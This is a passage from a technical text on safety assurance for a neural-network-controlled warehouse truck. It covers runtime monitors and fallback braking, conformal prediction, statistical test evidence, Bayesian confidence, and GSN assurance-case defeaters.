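Other designs correct the command instead of switching controllers. A filter can use a barrier function, such as the one in the previous section, which requires the truck to brake at 1.2 m/s² or harder at 16 m and 10 m/s. If the network proposes +1 m/s² there, the filter sends -1.2 m/s² to the brakes, but it leaves a proposal of -2 m/s² unchanged. A blending design mixes the commands of both controllers and gives the fallback more weight as danger approaches. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that conflicting commands can cancel out. If the learned controller would steer left around an obstacle and the fallback would steer right, an equal mixture steers straight at it.

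Run time assurance has worked in flight. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers who want to use complex learned controllers are now interested in the same concept. The primary controller here was a person, so the rescue does not show how a monitor would interact with a neural network. A single recovery also cannot show how often such a system fails or intervenes needlessly.

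### Why it can contain behaviour that nobody described

The proof of Goal 2.1 covers one set of weights, while an argument about the monitor and the fallback covers every command the learned controller could give, including commands nobody thought of. Hobbs and colleagues point out that safety verification therefore does not become harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. If the truck's developers retrain the network, they have to redo the 20 proofs about braking but not the argument about the monitor.

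This works only if the monitor acts while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently violates no safety limit, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the system can keep respecting those limits. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot brake in time. The monitor therefore has to act at the edge of the safe set, and the position of that edge depends on what the fallback can do.

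### The truck's switching distance

The truck's fallback controller cuts the motor and applies a separate spring brake until the truck stops. The monitor has its own distance and speed sensors, and its only check is whether the distance d is at most a switching distance D(v). If it is, the fallback takes over.

To derive D(v), the developers assume the worst that the network can do. Up to 0.4 s can pass between the moment the truck crosses the boundary and the moment the spring brake acts, because the monitor has to take a reading, confirm it with a second one and engage the brake. During this time the network may command the highest possible acceleration, +2 m/s². Afterwards the spring brake slows the truck by at least 3.5 m/s². At 8 m/s the calculation is:

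- During the delay the truck covers 8 × 0.4 + ½ × 2 × 0.4² = 3.36 m, or about 3.4 m.
- Its speed rises to 8 + 2 × 0.4 = 8.8 m/s.
- The spring brake then needs 8.8² / (2 × 3.5) = 11.06 m, or about 11.1 m.

The switching distance is therefore about 14.4 m. For a delay τ, a worst-case acceleration a and a guaranteed braking b, the general formula is

D(v) = vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

It gives 7.0 m at 5 m/s and 0.25 m for a stationary truck. If the motor cannot push the truck beyond 10 m/s, the largest value is 18.3 m, so the fallback never brakes in the region beyond 20 m where R2 forbids braking.

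With this switching distance, the truck stops in time on a dry floor whatever the network commands, but not on a wet floor. If the spring brake delivers only 2 m/s², the truck needs 8.8²/4 = 19.4 m to stop after the delay, or 22.7 m in all. The monitor still acts at 14.4 m, which leaves 11.1 m for braking, so the truck hits the obstacle at √(8.8² - 4 × 11.06), or about 5.8 m/s. The monitor and the fallback both work as designed, but nobody wrote a requirement for wet floors, so the monitor wrongly assumes that the brake delivers 3.5 m/s² there too.

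Even with the limiter from Goal 3.1, which holds the truck to 3 m/s on a wet floor, the monitor can underestimate the stopping distance. A truck that speeds up from 2.2 to 3 m/s during the delay needs 3.3 m to stop on the wet floor, but the monitor calculates 2.3 m. The developers therefore also have to test the spring brake at the entrance to each aisle, and use the measured deceleration in the formula if it is below 3.5 m/s².

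### What a monitor can watch

The switching distance is a safety limit. A monitor can also check whether the assumptions of a proof hold, or whether the network is receiving inputs unlike those in its training data.

| What the monitor watches | Question | Example for the truck | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Can the fallback still prevent the hazard? | Is d greater than D(v)? | A wrong constant in D(v) |
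| Proof assumption | Do the conditions of the proof hold now? | Brake test, distance check against a fixed post | A change between two checks |
| Unfamiliar input | Do the inputs resemble the training data? | Did training include many states near 6 m and 9 m/s? | A familiar input that now needs a different response |

Unfamiliar inputs have the weakest connection to safety. A truck moving at 0.3 m/s, 45 m from the nearest rack, may be in a state that training rarely included, but it is in no danger. The wet floor is dangerous, yet it leaves the network's inputs unchanged. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) raise the same difficulty about cars in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, where it is unclear how far an unusual image of a stop sign invalidates a guarantee against collisions. The truck's developers can use a monitor for unfamiliar inputs to collect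 states for further training, but Goal 4 should not rely on it.

Assumptions about the plant are more useful to check but often harder to measure. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* notes that some verified properties depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, and that others take too long to evaluate during operation. The floor's grip is one such hidden state.

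Another option is to infer the grip from the surroundings. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, analyse the hazards of an automated valet parking system and link braking execution to wet, snow-covered or sandy surfaces. During operation, a network of conditional probabilities turns measurements of the surroundings into a degree of confidence. Their worked example covers the object detector, not the brakes. A humidity sensor could indicate a wet floor before the truck enters an aisle, but the brake test measures the quantity in the formula directly.

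### Estimating confidence in a proof's assumptions

When no sensor can determine whether an assumption holds, a monitor can estimate the probability that it does. The 2021 study by Ruchkin and colleagues was an early attempt to connect such estimates to proofs about neural network controllers. They first prove that the closed loop is safe under explicit assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on recorded data, so that when it reports 80% confidence, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. Finally, they combine the monitors' outputs. If two assumptions must both hold and their monitors report 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest combination is the product, 0.72.

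They tried this on two simulated systems. The "mountain car" is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so its network must first drive up the opposite slope to gain speed. A run counts as safe if the car reaches the top within 110 steps. The other system is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. In both systems, one assumption was about the vehicle's state and the other was that it moved as the equations predicted.

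Some tests deliberately violated the assumptions. The hill was steeper than the proof allowed in some of the 2,002 car runs, and a fin could jam in about a third of the 194 underwater runs. The scores below give the probability that a monitor assigns more confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to an unsafe one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Monitor | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
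|---|---|---|
| State assumption alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion assumption alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Combining the monitors helped. The assumptions were relevant to safety, since the car succeeded in only 18% of cases when they failed, and the underwater vehicle in only 6%. But the product of the monitors' outputs sometimes overstated the chance of safety, by about 18 percentage points in the worst confidence range for both systems. Stricter tuning removed this error for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning rather than to make the final decision on safety.

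Their error bounds cover two assumptions, which must be independent given the combined confidence. They consider this condition conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. Shared causes are most dangerous where only one of several assumptions has to hold, as with redundant sensors. If each of two sensors works with probability 0.9, the probability that at least one works is 0.99 if they fail independently, but only 0.9 if they always fail together, for example because the same dust blinds both.

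### Checking a certificate while the system runs

Verifying a certificate over every possible state can take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes a monitor that checks the certificate only where the system might go next. At each step, the monitor calculates a region containing every state the system could reach within a lookahead period, given the limits on its commands. If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor verifies the certificate along the part of its boundary that lies in the region. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller.

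The system keeps moving while the monitor runs each check. If the monitor measures every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds of warning, the monitor must look ahead by h + 2ε seconds and finish each check within ε seconds. For a truck that needs 2.5 s of warning and takes a measurement every 0.1 s, the lookahead is 2.7 s.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. Full verification of the neural network certificates took 50 seconds for the smallest and produced no result within two hours for one with eight layers of 16 units. The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead.

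Full verification had shown that another certificate, with 16 layers, was wrong. The monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 4 seconds, and in 181 runs with a lookahead of 20 seconds. A warning does not mean that the satellite was about to leave its safe region, because the calculated region also includes states that the controller would never steer it to. A longer lookahead therefore gives earlier warnings but also more unnecessary ones.

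The guarantee holds only if every check finishes within 100 milliseconds, and an average check time of 16 milliseconds does not show that. Henzinger and colleagues expect checks to take longer near the boundary of the certified region, where a timely answer matters most. They also acknowledge that a system already close to the boundary may leave the region before the fallback can react.

### Conformal prediction

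Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds an error margin to any prediction without assuming how the errors are distributed. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use it to predict, while a system is running, whether it will violate a requirement. They write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic for measured quantities.

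Suppose a program predicts, one second into each approach, how much distance the truck will have left when it stops. The developers record 99 further approaches, calculate the predicted distance minus the actual distance for each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. To allow a failure probability δ of 5%, they take the error in position (99 + 1) × (1 - 0.05) = 95, which might be 0.6 m. The monitor then raises an alarm if the predicted distance is 0.6 m or less.

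This works because the next approach adds a hundredth error, which is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred. This new error has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the error in position 95. If it is no larger, a prediction above 0.6 m means that some distance will be left.

In a simulator of the F-16, Lindemann and colleagues predicted whether the aircraft would stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 runs for calibration and 100 for testing. The prediction error stayed within the margin in 96 tests, and every flight that the monitor passed was safe. In a driving simulator, they tested a car whose neural network had learned by imitation to stay in its lane. With 200 calibration runs, the error stayed within the margin in 95 of 100 tests, and one run that the monitor passed violated the requirement.

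The guarantee depends on several conditions that a safety case has to state:

- The calibration runs and the new run must come independently from the same distribution. A retrained network changes that distribution, so the developers have to calibrate again, whereas the switching distance stays valid.
- The 95% is an average over all runs. If 2% of the approaches take place on a wet floor, every prediction on a wet floor can be wrong without breaking the guarantee.
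- The guarantee does not promise that 95% of the runs without an alarm are safe. Among 1,000 runs, up to 50 predictions may be too optimistic by more than the margin. If the monitor passes only 100 of these runs, half of them could be unsafe.
- It covers one prediction at one time. If the monitor makes 30 predictions per approach, a simple way to keep the total failure probability at 5% is to allow each prediction a thirtieth of that, which takes at least 599 calibration runs.

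Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data to support a low failure probability. To reach the 1 in 100,000 of Goal 1, the developers would need at least 99,999 calibration runs, and these would provide no evidence about a floor that none of them included. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to warning the supervisor than to deciding when to brake.

### How monitors fail

A monitor can detect danger too late. If the truck's delay grows from 0.4 to 0.5 s, the switching distance at 8 m/s rises by 1.4 m, and a monitor that still uses the old value lets the truck hit the obstacle. Late detection is a particular risk for designs that calculate reachable states during operation, because a small onboard computer may not finish in time. Jäger and colleagues therefore do the demanding calculations before deployment. They tested their Simplex design on a physical robot driven by a network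 that imitates another controller. They report that the design kept the robot safe and that each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands. An assessor should ask whether 4.13 milliseconds is the longest time they measured or a proven limit.

In some states, neither controller can prevent a collision, but the fallback can make it worse. If a pallet falls 6 m in front of a truck moving at 8 m/s, a network that immediately brakes at 4 m/s² reduces the impact speed to 4 m/s. If the switch replaces the network's command with the fallback's 3.5 m/s² after 0.4 s, the truck hits the pallet at 4.4 m/s. The switch should therefore apply the stronger of the two braking commands. People can also create unrecoverable states, for example by turning on the protection when the system is already too close to a hazard,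 as in the Have Leash analysis.

The monitor's caution causes false alarms. At 8 m/s it acts at 14.4 m, but the braking rule in Goal 2.1 requires full braking only at 10 m. A network that holds its speed until the rule applies would trigger the fallback on every fast approach, and warehouse staff might look for a way to switch it off. Retraining can avoid this, because a network that starts to brake at 3 m/s² just before the switching distance never crosses it. A faster monitor would also help, since cutting its delay to 0.1 s would reduce the switching distance to 10.4 m. Jäger and colleagues report that underestimating the region from which the fallback can recover also causes early switching. They reduce this by calculating the region for the current conditions and choosing among several fallback controllers.

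A system can also switch back and forth between the network and the fallback. Suppose the truck's monitor returned control to the network as soon as d exceeded D(v) again. After braking from 8 m/s for a tenth of a second, the truck would be 13.6 m from the rack at 7.65 m/s, where the switching distance is 13.4 m. The network would take over, hold that speed and trigger the fallback again a tenth of a second later. This chattering wears out the brakes and repeatedly brings the truck to the edge of the safe set. Engineers can prevent it by requiring a minimum time in each mode. Goal 4.2 goes further and keeps the spring brake on until the truck stops. A person then has to release it, which gives someone a reason to find out what happened and adds a record to the field data.

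Faults can affect the network and the monitor together. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), duplicate computers remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design errors, and using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces shared faults. If the truck's network measures distance with a laser, its monitor could use radar. This protects against a dirty lens, but not against a wrong assumption built into both systems. Both the braking rule and D(v) assume that the obstacle stands still. If another truck reverses towards this one at 1 m/s, it covers 2.9 m while this truck is stopping from 8 m/s. The formula omits that distance, and using two independent sensors does not correct the omission.

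A fallback that rarely acts may have failed long before anyone needs it. If the spring brake seizes unnoticed about once in 1,000 days and engineers test it once a year, it is out of order about 16% of the time. Daily testing reduces this to 0.05%. The test at the entrance to each aisle exercises the brake many times a day and also supplies the value for the formula.

### Whether the monitor needs complete requirements too

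The wet floor raises a doubt about the whole approach, because developers who could not write complete requirements for a network have no obvious reason to expect complete requirements for its monitor. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, built an assurance argument for a neural network behind a safety filter and acknowledge that the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar limit in earlier runtime filters for vehicles, which focus on collisions, drivable areas and whether a manoeuvre is feasible rather than on whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission. The truck's monitor would likewise allow the network to park the truck in front of a fire exit.

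The main reply is that a monitor needs fewer and simpler requirements. According to Rowanhill and colleagues, adding a filter means that the argument must also verify the filter's properties, but the properties it needs from the controller and the vehicle can be simpler. The requirements on the truck's network have to specify good commands throughout the range of distances and speeds, while the monitor needs one formula and a handful of conditions, most of which are physical quantities that an engineer can measure. A tester can check whether b = 3.5 m/s² is correct, but has nothing to look for when the network's requirements leave out a situation.

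Rowanhill and colleagues caution that the filter's properties are often numerous and need careful thought. The evidence for a correct barrier function alone includes an approved specification of the constraint, a reviewed model of the vehicle, limits on disturbances, documented delays, a mathematical derivation and an analysis of corner cases. If there are several barrier functions, the filter must always be able to satisfy all of them at once, which is another form of the consistency condition for requirements.

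The reply is strongest for systems with a safe state that is easy to reach. A truck stopped in a closed aisle endangers nobody, so its fallback only has to stop it. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a fallback that pulls up to avoid the ground may climb towards other traffic. An insulin pump fallback that stops the dose protects a patient whose glucose is falling, but harms one whose glucose is too high. When no safe state is easy to reach, designers have to specify more of the behaviour they want, and the monitor's requirements become more like those of the original controller.

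### The monitor in the safety argument

The wet floor also refutes Goal 4, which promised that the truck would stop in time whatever else went wrong. Goals 4.1 to 4.3 stay the same, but the developers replace Goal 4 with a claim about the network's commands, state the conditions on which it depends and add Goal 4.4:

- Goal 4: "Whatever the network commands, the monitor and the fallback controller stop the truck before it reaches a stationary obstacle."
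- Context 3, attached to Goal 4: "The delay is at most 0.4 s, acceleration is at most 2 m/s², the spring brake delivers at least the value used in D(v), the monitor's readings are exact, and each trip starts outside the switching distance."
- Goal 4.4: "The conditions in Context 3 hold on every trip."

The derivation of D(v) and a review of the monitor's program support Goal 4.1, which requires a timely alarm. The program has complete requirements and is only a few lines long, so a reviewer can trace each line to the formula. Tests of the spring brake support Goal 4.2, which requires braking to a standstill. Goal 4.3, which requires that no single fault disable both the network's braking and the monitor, needs the list of sensors, power supplies and assumptions that the two branches share.

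Goal 4.4 needs the most evidence. The brake test and timing measurements support parts of it. Assuming exact sensor readings is as unrealistic for the monitor as it was for the network. If the monitor's sensors can read 0.1 m too far and 0.1 m/s too slow, the developers have to add about 0.4 m to the switching distance at 8 m/s.

The new wording also weakens the division into three branches, which was supposed to cover every cause of a collision. For example, oil spilled halfway down the aisle after the truck has passed its brake test is not on the list of threats, and it violates a condition in Context 3. None of the three branches covers the spill, so reviewers have to record it as a defeater of Goal 4.4.

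## Judging the remaining doubt before and after release

Besides known doubts such as the oil spill, a reviewer of the finished argument also has to judge the doubts that nobody has thought of. Tests can help with these because testers count collisions whatever the cause. If the truck drives down the aisle 10,000 times without hitting anything, no missing requirement or unlisted threat caused a crash on those trips.

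### What a clean record supports

If p is the unknown probability that a trip ends in a collision, the chance of n trips in a row without one is (1 - p)ⁿ. A reviewer can rule out every value of p that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest remaining p solves (1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) ≈ -3.0, and because ln(1 - p) is close to -p when p is small, the largest remaining p is about 3/n.

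After n trips without a collision, the reviewer can claim at 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 3/n per trip. The 95% means that a truck with a higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

Meeting Goal 1 requires about 300,000 trips without a collision. At 200 trips a day per truck, that would take one truck four years, or ten identical trucks five months. A single collision during those trips would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the number of trips needed to about 474,000.

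Road vehicles need much more testing. Suppose that a self-driving car may have at most one collision per 3.85 million km. Demonstrating this takes about 11.5 million test km without a collision. At an average of 50 km/h, a single car would have to drive day and night for 26 years.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists the conditions that make such a number valid. The testers must draw the trips at random from the operational profile, the mix of situations that the system meets in use. The test set-up must reproduce the real surroundings, somebody must judge each result correctly, and the future must resemble the past. In the truck calculation, one collision adds only 58% to the number of tests needed, which doesn't support the paper's claim that the number is "astronomical" once there are failures. Repairs add more testing than that,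 because developers usually repair a system after it fails and the count for the repaired system starts again.

A reviewer can also count only randomly sampled tests when estimating the rate. Targeted trials of the AMLAS-RL delivery vehicle exposed a weakness that random trials had missed, but including them would distort the estimate, because they started the vehicle closer to an obstacle than it would normally start in use.

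### One rate for many situations

The 3/n rule treats every trip as having the same chance of failure. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show how much variation a single rate can leave out. They tested an object detector on driving images and measured its recall for people, the share of people in the images that it found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
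| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure looks very precise because it is based on 24,650 people, but only 22 of them appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. CUBICS divides the operating domain into situations, counts results separately in each, and weights them by how often each situation occurs. It starts every count with one assumed success and one assumed failure, so the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk is 6/24, or 25%. The detector also missed the only truck that appeared on a foggy night. A plain count gives a recall of zero for that case, whereas CUBICS gives 33% and marks the estimate as very uncertain.

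The method depends on sorting records into the correct situations. Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day records into the rarer situations and concluded that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations without making the estimates overconfident, but their own formula does not support this. If a tenth of the 4,242 clear-day records were misfiled under fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for that situation would wrongly rise from 25% to about 63%, while its stated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.0045.

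The same thing can happen to the truck. Suppose that 2% of its 300,000 clean trips took place on a wet floor. Those 6,000 trips alone show only that the collision rate on a wet floor is below 1 in 2,000. If the true rate is just under that and a rainy winter makes 20% of the trips wet, the truck will collide about once in 10,000 trips. That is ten times as often as Goal 1 allows, although the truck has not changed.

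Mistakes in judging the results also matter. In a second example by Burton and colleagues, a component passes 39,800 recall tests and fails 200, which gives a recall of 99.5%. Adjusting for doubt about label quality lowers the estimate to 98.76% and puts the lower confidence bound below the target. This is equivalent to counting 296 of the passes as failures. Sampling error alone would lower the estimate only to about 99.44%, so doubt about the labels lowers it more than ten times as much. Adding more images with labels of the same quality would not remove this doubt.

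*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) recommends including such doubt cautiously, by assuming that every labelling fault hides a real failure and counting the probability of these faults towards the safety target. For the truck, an unreported scrape is equivalent to a wrong label. If staff report only half of the collisions, the truck needs 600,000 trips without a reported collision instead of 300,000.

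### Adding prior confidence

The 3/n rule leaves out everything else the developers know, including the 20 proofs about the braking rule. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge: an assessor states how probable each failure rate seems before the tests, then updates those probabilities with the results. However, few assessors can justify an initial probability for every possible rate.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only partial prior knowledge. The assessor might state only that they are 90% confident the failure rate is at most some small value. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with this belief leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. They warn that common default priors, such as treating all rates as equally likely, add unjustified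 assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare.

For the truck, let θ be the assessor's confidence that the collision rate is at most 1 in a million (ε), and let q be the required rate of 1 in 100,000. In the worst case, the favourable belief sits exactly at ε and the rest sits just above q, because clean trips then do least to separate the two. After n clean trips, the confidence that Goal 1 holds is at least

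θ(1 - ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 - ε)ⁿ + (1 - θ)(1 - q)ⁿ]

If the assessor's prior confidence θ is 0.9, about 83,000 clean trips raise the confidence to 95%. If θ is 0.5, it takes about 327,000, more than the 3/n rule requires. If θ is 0.95, it takes none, because the assessor assumed 95% confidence from the start. A reviewer should therefore examine the reasons for θ before looking at the trips.

Zhao and colleagues want to derive the prior belief from the work done while developing the network. They divide the network's error into a part that no classifier could avoid, a part due to the chosen type of network, and a part due to imperfect training. Good design and training reduce the last two, and formal verification of robustness can provide evidence about them. In their GSN argument, this evidence supports the prior belief, and a separate goal covers the assumptions of the inference.

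These assumptions are demanding because the trials must be independent, the network must stay frozen, and the operational profile must not change. Zhao and colleagues list justifying these assumptions as an open challenge. They also suggest releasing a system with restrictions and relaxing them as confidence grows, which conflicts with the assumption of a constant profile. If the truck spends its first year limited to 5 m/s, its clean record is poor evidence that it is safe at 10 m/s, where the stopping distance is four times as long.

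Their framework is for classifiers, where each image is a separate demand. Developers can apply it to the truck only if they treat a whole trip as one demand, because successive commands within a trip are not independent.

### The dispute over testing learned components

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that developers can justify a useful θ for a learned component. They start from aviation, where a catastrophic failure must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If nothing else is known about a system, running for n hours without failure gives it only about an even chance of running for another n. Showing that a system meets the aviation requirement by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

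Aircraft software avoids this problem because engineers understand its design and have good reasons to think it contains few or no faults. If they are 95% confident that it has none, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that n hours without failure support a claim about the next 10n hours. Engineers can then proceed in stages, using the evidence from each year of operation to justify the next, which is called bootstrapping. Early users face a higher risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable if the assurance is adequate at every stage.

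A learned component lacks the first step, because developers find its weights by experiment and nobody understands its operation well enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults. Testing also misses events that nobody would think to include. In one accident in San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian under a self-driving Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have contained that situation. They add that such difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as testers consider more of them.

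The answer to this dispute depends on the evidence for the prior confidence. For a large image network, the available proofs cover small changes to single pictures, and Zhao and colleagues themselves say that these results cannot justify claims about a whole system. For a controller with two inputs, however, proofs can cover the entire input range. The truck's developers can also base much of θ on the monitor and the fallback controller, which Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer because engineers can fully understand both.

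Whether testing is enough also depends on the required failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing could provide adequate assurance where modest confidence is enough and the assumptions are justified, but they warn that ordinary benchmark tests do not qualify. At 200 trips a day, Goal 1 allows one collision in 500 days, in an aisle that people cannot enter, and testing can demonstrate that rate. If people shared the aisle and a collision could kill, the developers would need a far lower rate and could not rely on counting trips to demonstrate it.

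### Defeaters and the dialectic notation

Reviewers cannot settle every doubt with numbers. The dialectic extension in the 2021 GSN standard lets a reviewer record a doubt in the diagram, such as a suspicion that the verifier has an error or that someone will leave the gate open. The reviewer writes the doubt as a separate goal, called a defeater, and draws a dashed arrow from it to the element it challenges. The defeater can have its own evidence. If it succeeds, the reviewer crosses out the challenged element. The author can answer by changing the argument or by challenging the defeater in the same way.

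| Defeater | What it challenges | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepted a false proof. | Goal 2.1.3 | A second verifier with independent code proves the same 20 strips. | Defeater answered |
| Someone leaves the gate open. | Assumption 1 | A lock stops the truck while the gate is open. | Answered once someone has tested the lock |
| Oil spills after the truck passes its brake test. | Goal 4.4 | None, because this can happen. | Goal crossed out and reworded |
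| Something that matters is missing from both lists. | Strategy 1 | No evidence can exclude it. | Open |

Goal 4.4 was the claim that the monitor's conditions hold on every trip, and a single spill refutes it. The developers can replace it with a claim about frequency. Suppose that the cleaning records show a spill after the brake test on 1 trip in 20,000, and that the truck has to brake hard on the oil on 1 in 50 of those trips. If it collides every time this happens, spills cause one collision in a million trips, a tenth of what Goal 1 allows. The developers need evidence for both figures, and the second is harder to obtain because nobody routinely records where the truck brakes hard.

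Suppose a developer had added the goal that the requirements and the list of threats include everything that matters. The reviewer refutes it with the oil spill. The developer adds oil to the list, and the next reviewer asks about a sheet of plastic film hanging in front of the distance sensor. Each addition answers one defeater, but the goal remains just as easy to refute with another.

Assurance 2.0, the approach to assurance cases that Bloomfield and Rushby favour, gives a further reason to leave out the completeness goal. They hold that a strong case should rest on established theories, undergo dialectical examination and be indefeasible, meaning that no unresolved defeater remains in the finished case. The completeness goal can't meet this last criterion.

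The last defeater in the table remains, and it is a problem for the criterion itself because a reviewer can say of any system that something may be missing. If this counts as an unresolved defeater, no safety case passes, but if reviewers may ignore it, they ignore the doubt that matters most for a learned controller.

The truck's developers can avoid this by making a claim that the doubt does not refute. They add Goal 5, "Causes that nobody has listed lead to a collision on fewer than 1 in 200,000 trips". This takes up half of the rate that Goal 1 allows, so the goals about listed causes must share the other half. Unlisted causes refute Goal 5 only if they lead to collisions too often, and a clean record is evidence that they do not. By the 3/n rule, the record must cover 600,000 trips, or fewer with justified prior confidence. Until it is long enough, Goal 5 remains undeveloped, and whoever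 approves the release has to decide openly whether to accept that.

### Confidence that changes during operation

A defeater in this notation either succeeds or fails, so it represents a refuted claim better than a gradual loss of confidence. Safety performance indicators (SPIs) can record a gradual loss. An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car should keep one metre away from pedestrians. Passing closer harms nobody, but frequent violations suggest that the car's sensors are dirty or its safety case is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby see no conflict between SPIs and the demand that critical claims be indefeasible, because SPIs test lesser claims.

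*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) connects an SPI to a GSN goal about a network that detects traffic cones. In design tests, the network found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66%. In a driving simulator, a monitor examined ten frames at a time and recorded a violation for each frame in which the network missed at least half of the nearby cones. Ten frames without a violation raise the belief in the goal slightly. A violation lowers it at once, and by more than ordinary Bayesian updating would, because the researchers want a prompt response to danger. In one scenario, the network missed several cones, probably because they hid one another, and the belief dropped and then recovered slowly.

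The chosen threshold weakens the link between the SPI and the goal. A network that misses four cones in ten never causes a violation, so its record steadily raises belief in a goal that depends on a recall of 95.66%. The monitor also compares the network with the simulator's exact list of cones, which a real car does not have. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs accurate data and suitable thresholds, and that it assumes successive groups of frames are independent.

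An SPI for the truck should therefore measure the same quantity as the claim. A good choice is the distance left to the obstacle after the fallback controller stops the truck, since the goal is to stop before the obstacle and the calculation predicts this distance.

### A near miss and a missing requirement

Failures in operation reveal causes that the developers missed. Airlines and manufacturers report and investigate incidents, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can order repairs to a whole fleet or ground it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. This improvement depends on people investigating minor events before a serious one happens.

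Suppose that, after the truck has been in service for three months, its monitor acts at 8 m/s, 14.4 m from an obstacle, when the network has been holding its speed. The truck should stop with about 2.1 m to spare, but it stops with 0.7 m. The floor is dry, the load is light and the brakes pass their test. The person who releases the spring brake finds that the obstacle was another truck, which had been reversing towards it at 0.5 m/s. The other truck covered more than a metre in the 2.7 seconds that the first took to stop. If it had been reversing at 1 m/s, the two would have collided.

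Nothing had failed. Assumption 1 excludes people from the aisle but does not cover trucks, and no requirement obliged the warehouse to keep other trucks out or the developers to allow for their motion.

The simplest repair is a lock that admits one truck to the aisle at a time, which leaves the network alone. If the warehouse needs two trucks there, the developers have to allow for an obstacle that approaches at, say, 1 m/s:

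- The braking rule becomes "brake fully whenever d is at most v²/8 + v/4 + 2.3". The term v/4 is the distance that the other truck covers while this one brakes, and the extra 0.3 m allows for its motion between commands and for slightly weak brakes.
- The monitor's switching distance rises from 14.4 to 17.3 m at 8 m/s, and from 18.3 to 21.5 m at top speed.

The second change creates a new conflict. R2 forbids braking beyond 20 m, but at top speed the fallback controller may now have to act at 21.5 m, and the network has to brake even earlier to avoid triggering it. The developers must therefore raise the limit in R2, recheck all the requirements for consistency and retrain the network.

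### What retraining invalidates

After retraining, any evidence about how the old network behaved may no longer apply.

| Evidence | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 proofs of the braking rule | repeat | A proof covers one set of weights. |
| Comparison of the installed software with the verified file | repeat | The file is new. |
| Measured delay of the network's command | check | A larger network takes longer to run. |
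| Calibration runs for conformal prediction | repeat | The prediction errors may have a new distribution. |
| Collision-free trips | start a new count | They measured the old network's collision rate. |
| Threat analysis | review | A new reward or new data can bring back last-moment braking. |
| Tests of the spring brake | keep | The network plays no part in them. |

This list applies when only the network changes. After the near miss, the developers also changed the braking rule and the switching distance, so they have to repeat the calculations behind Goals 2.2 and 4.1 as well.

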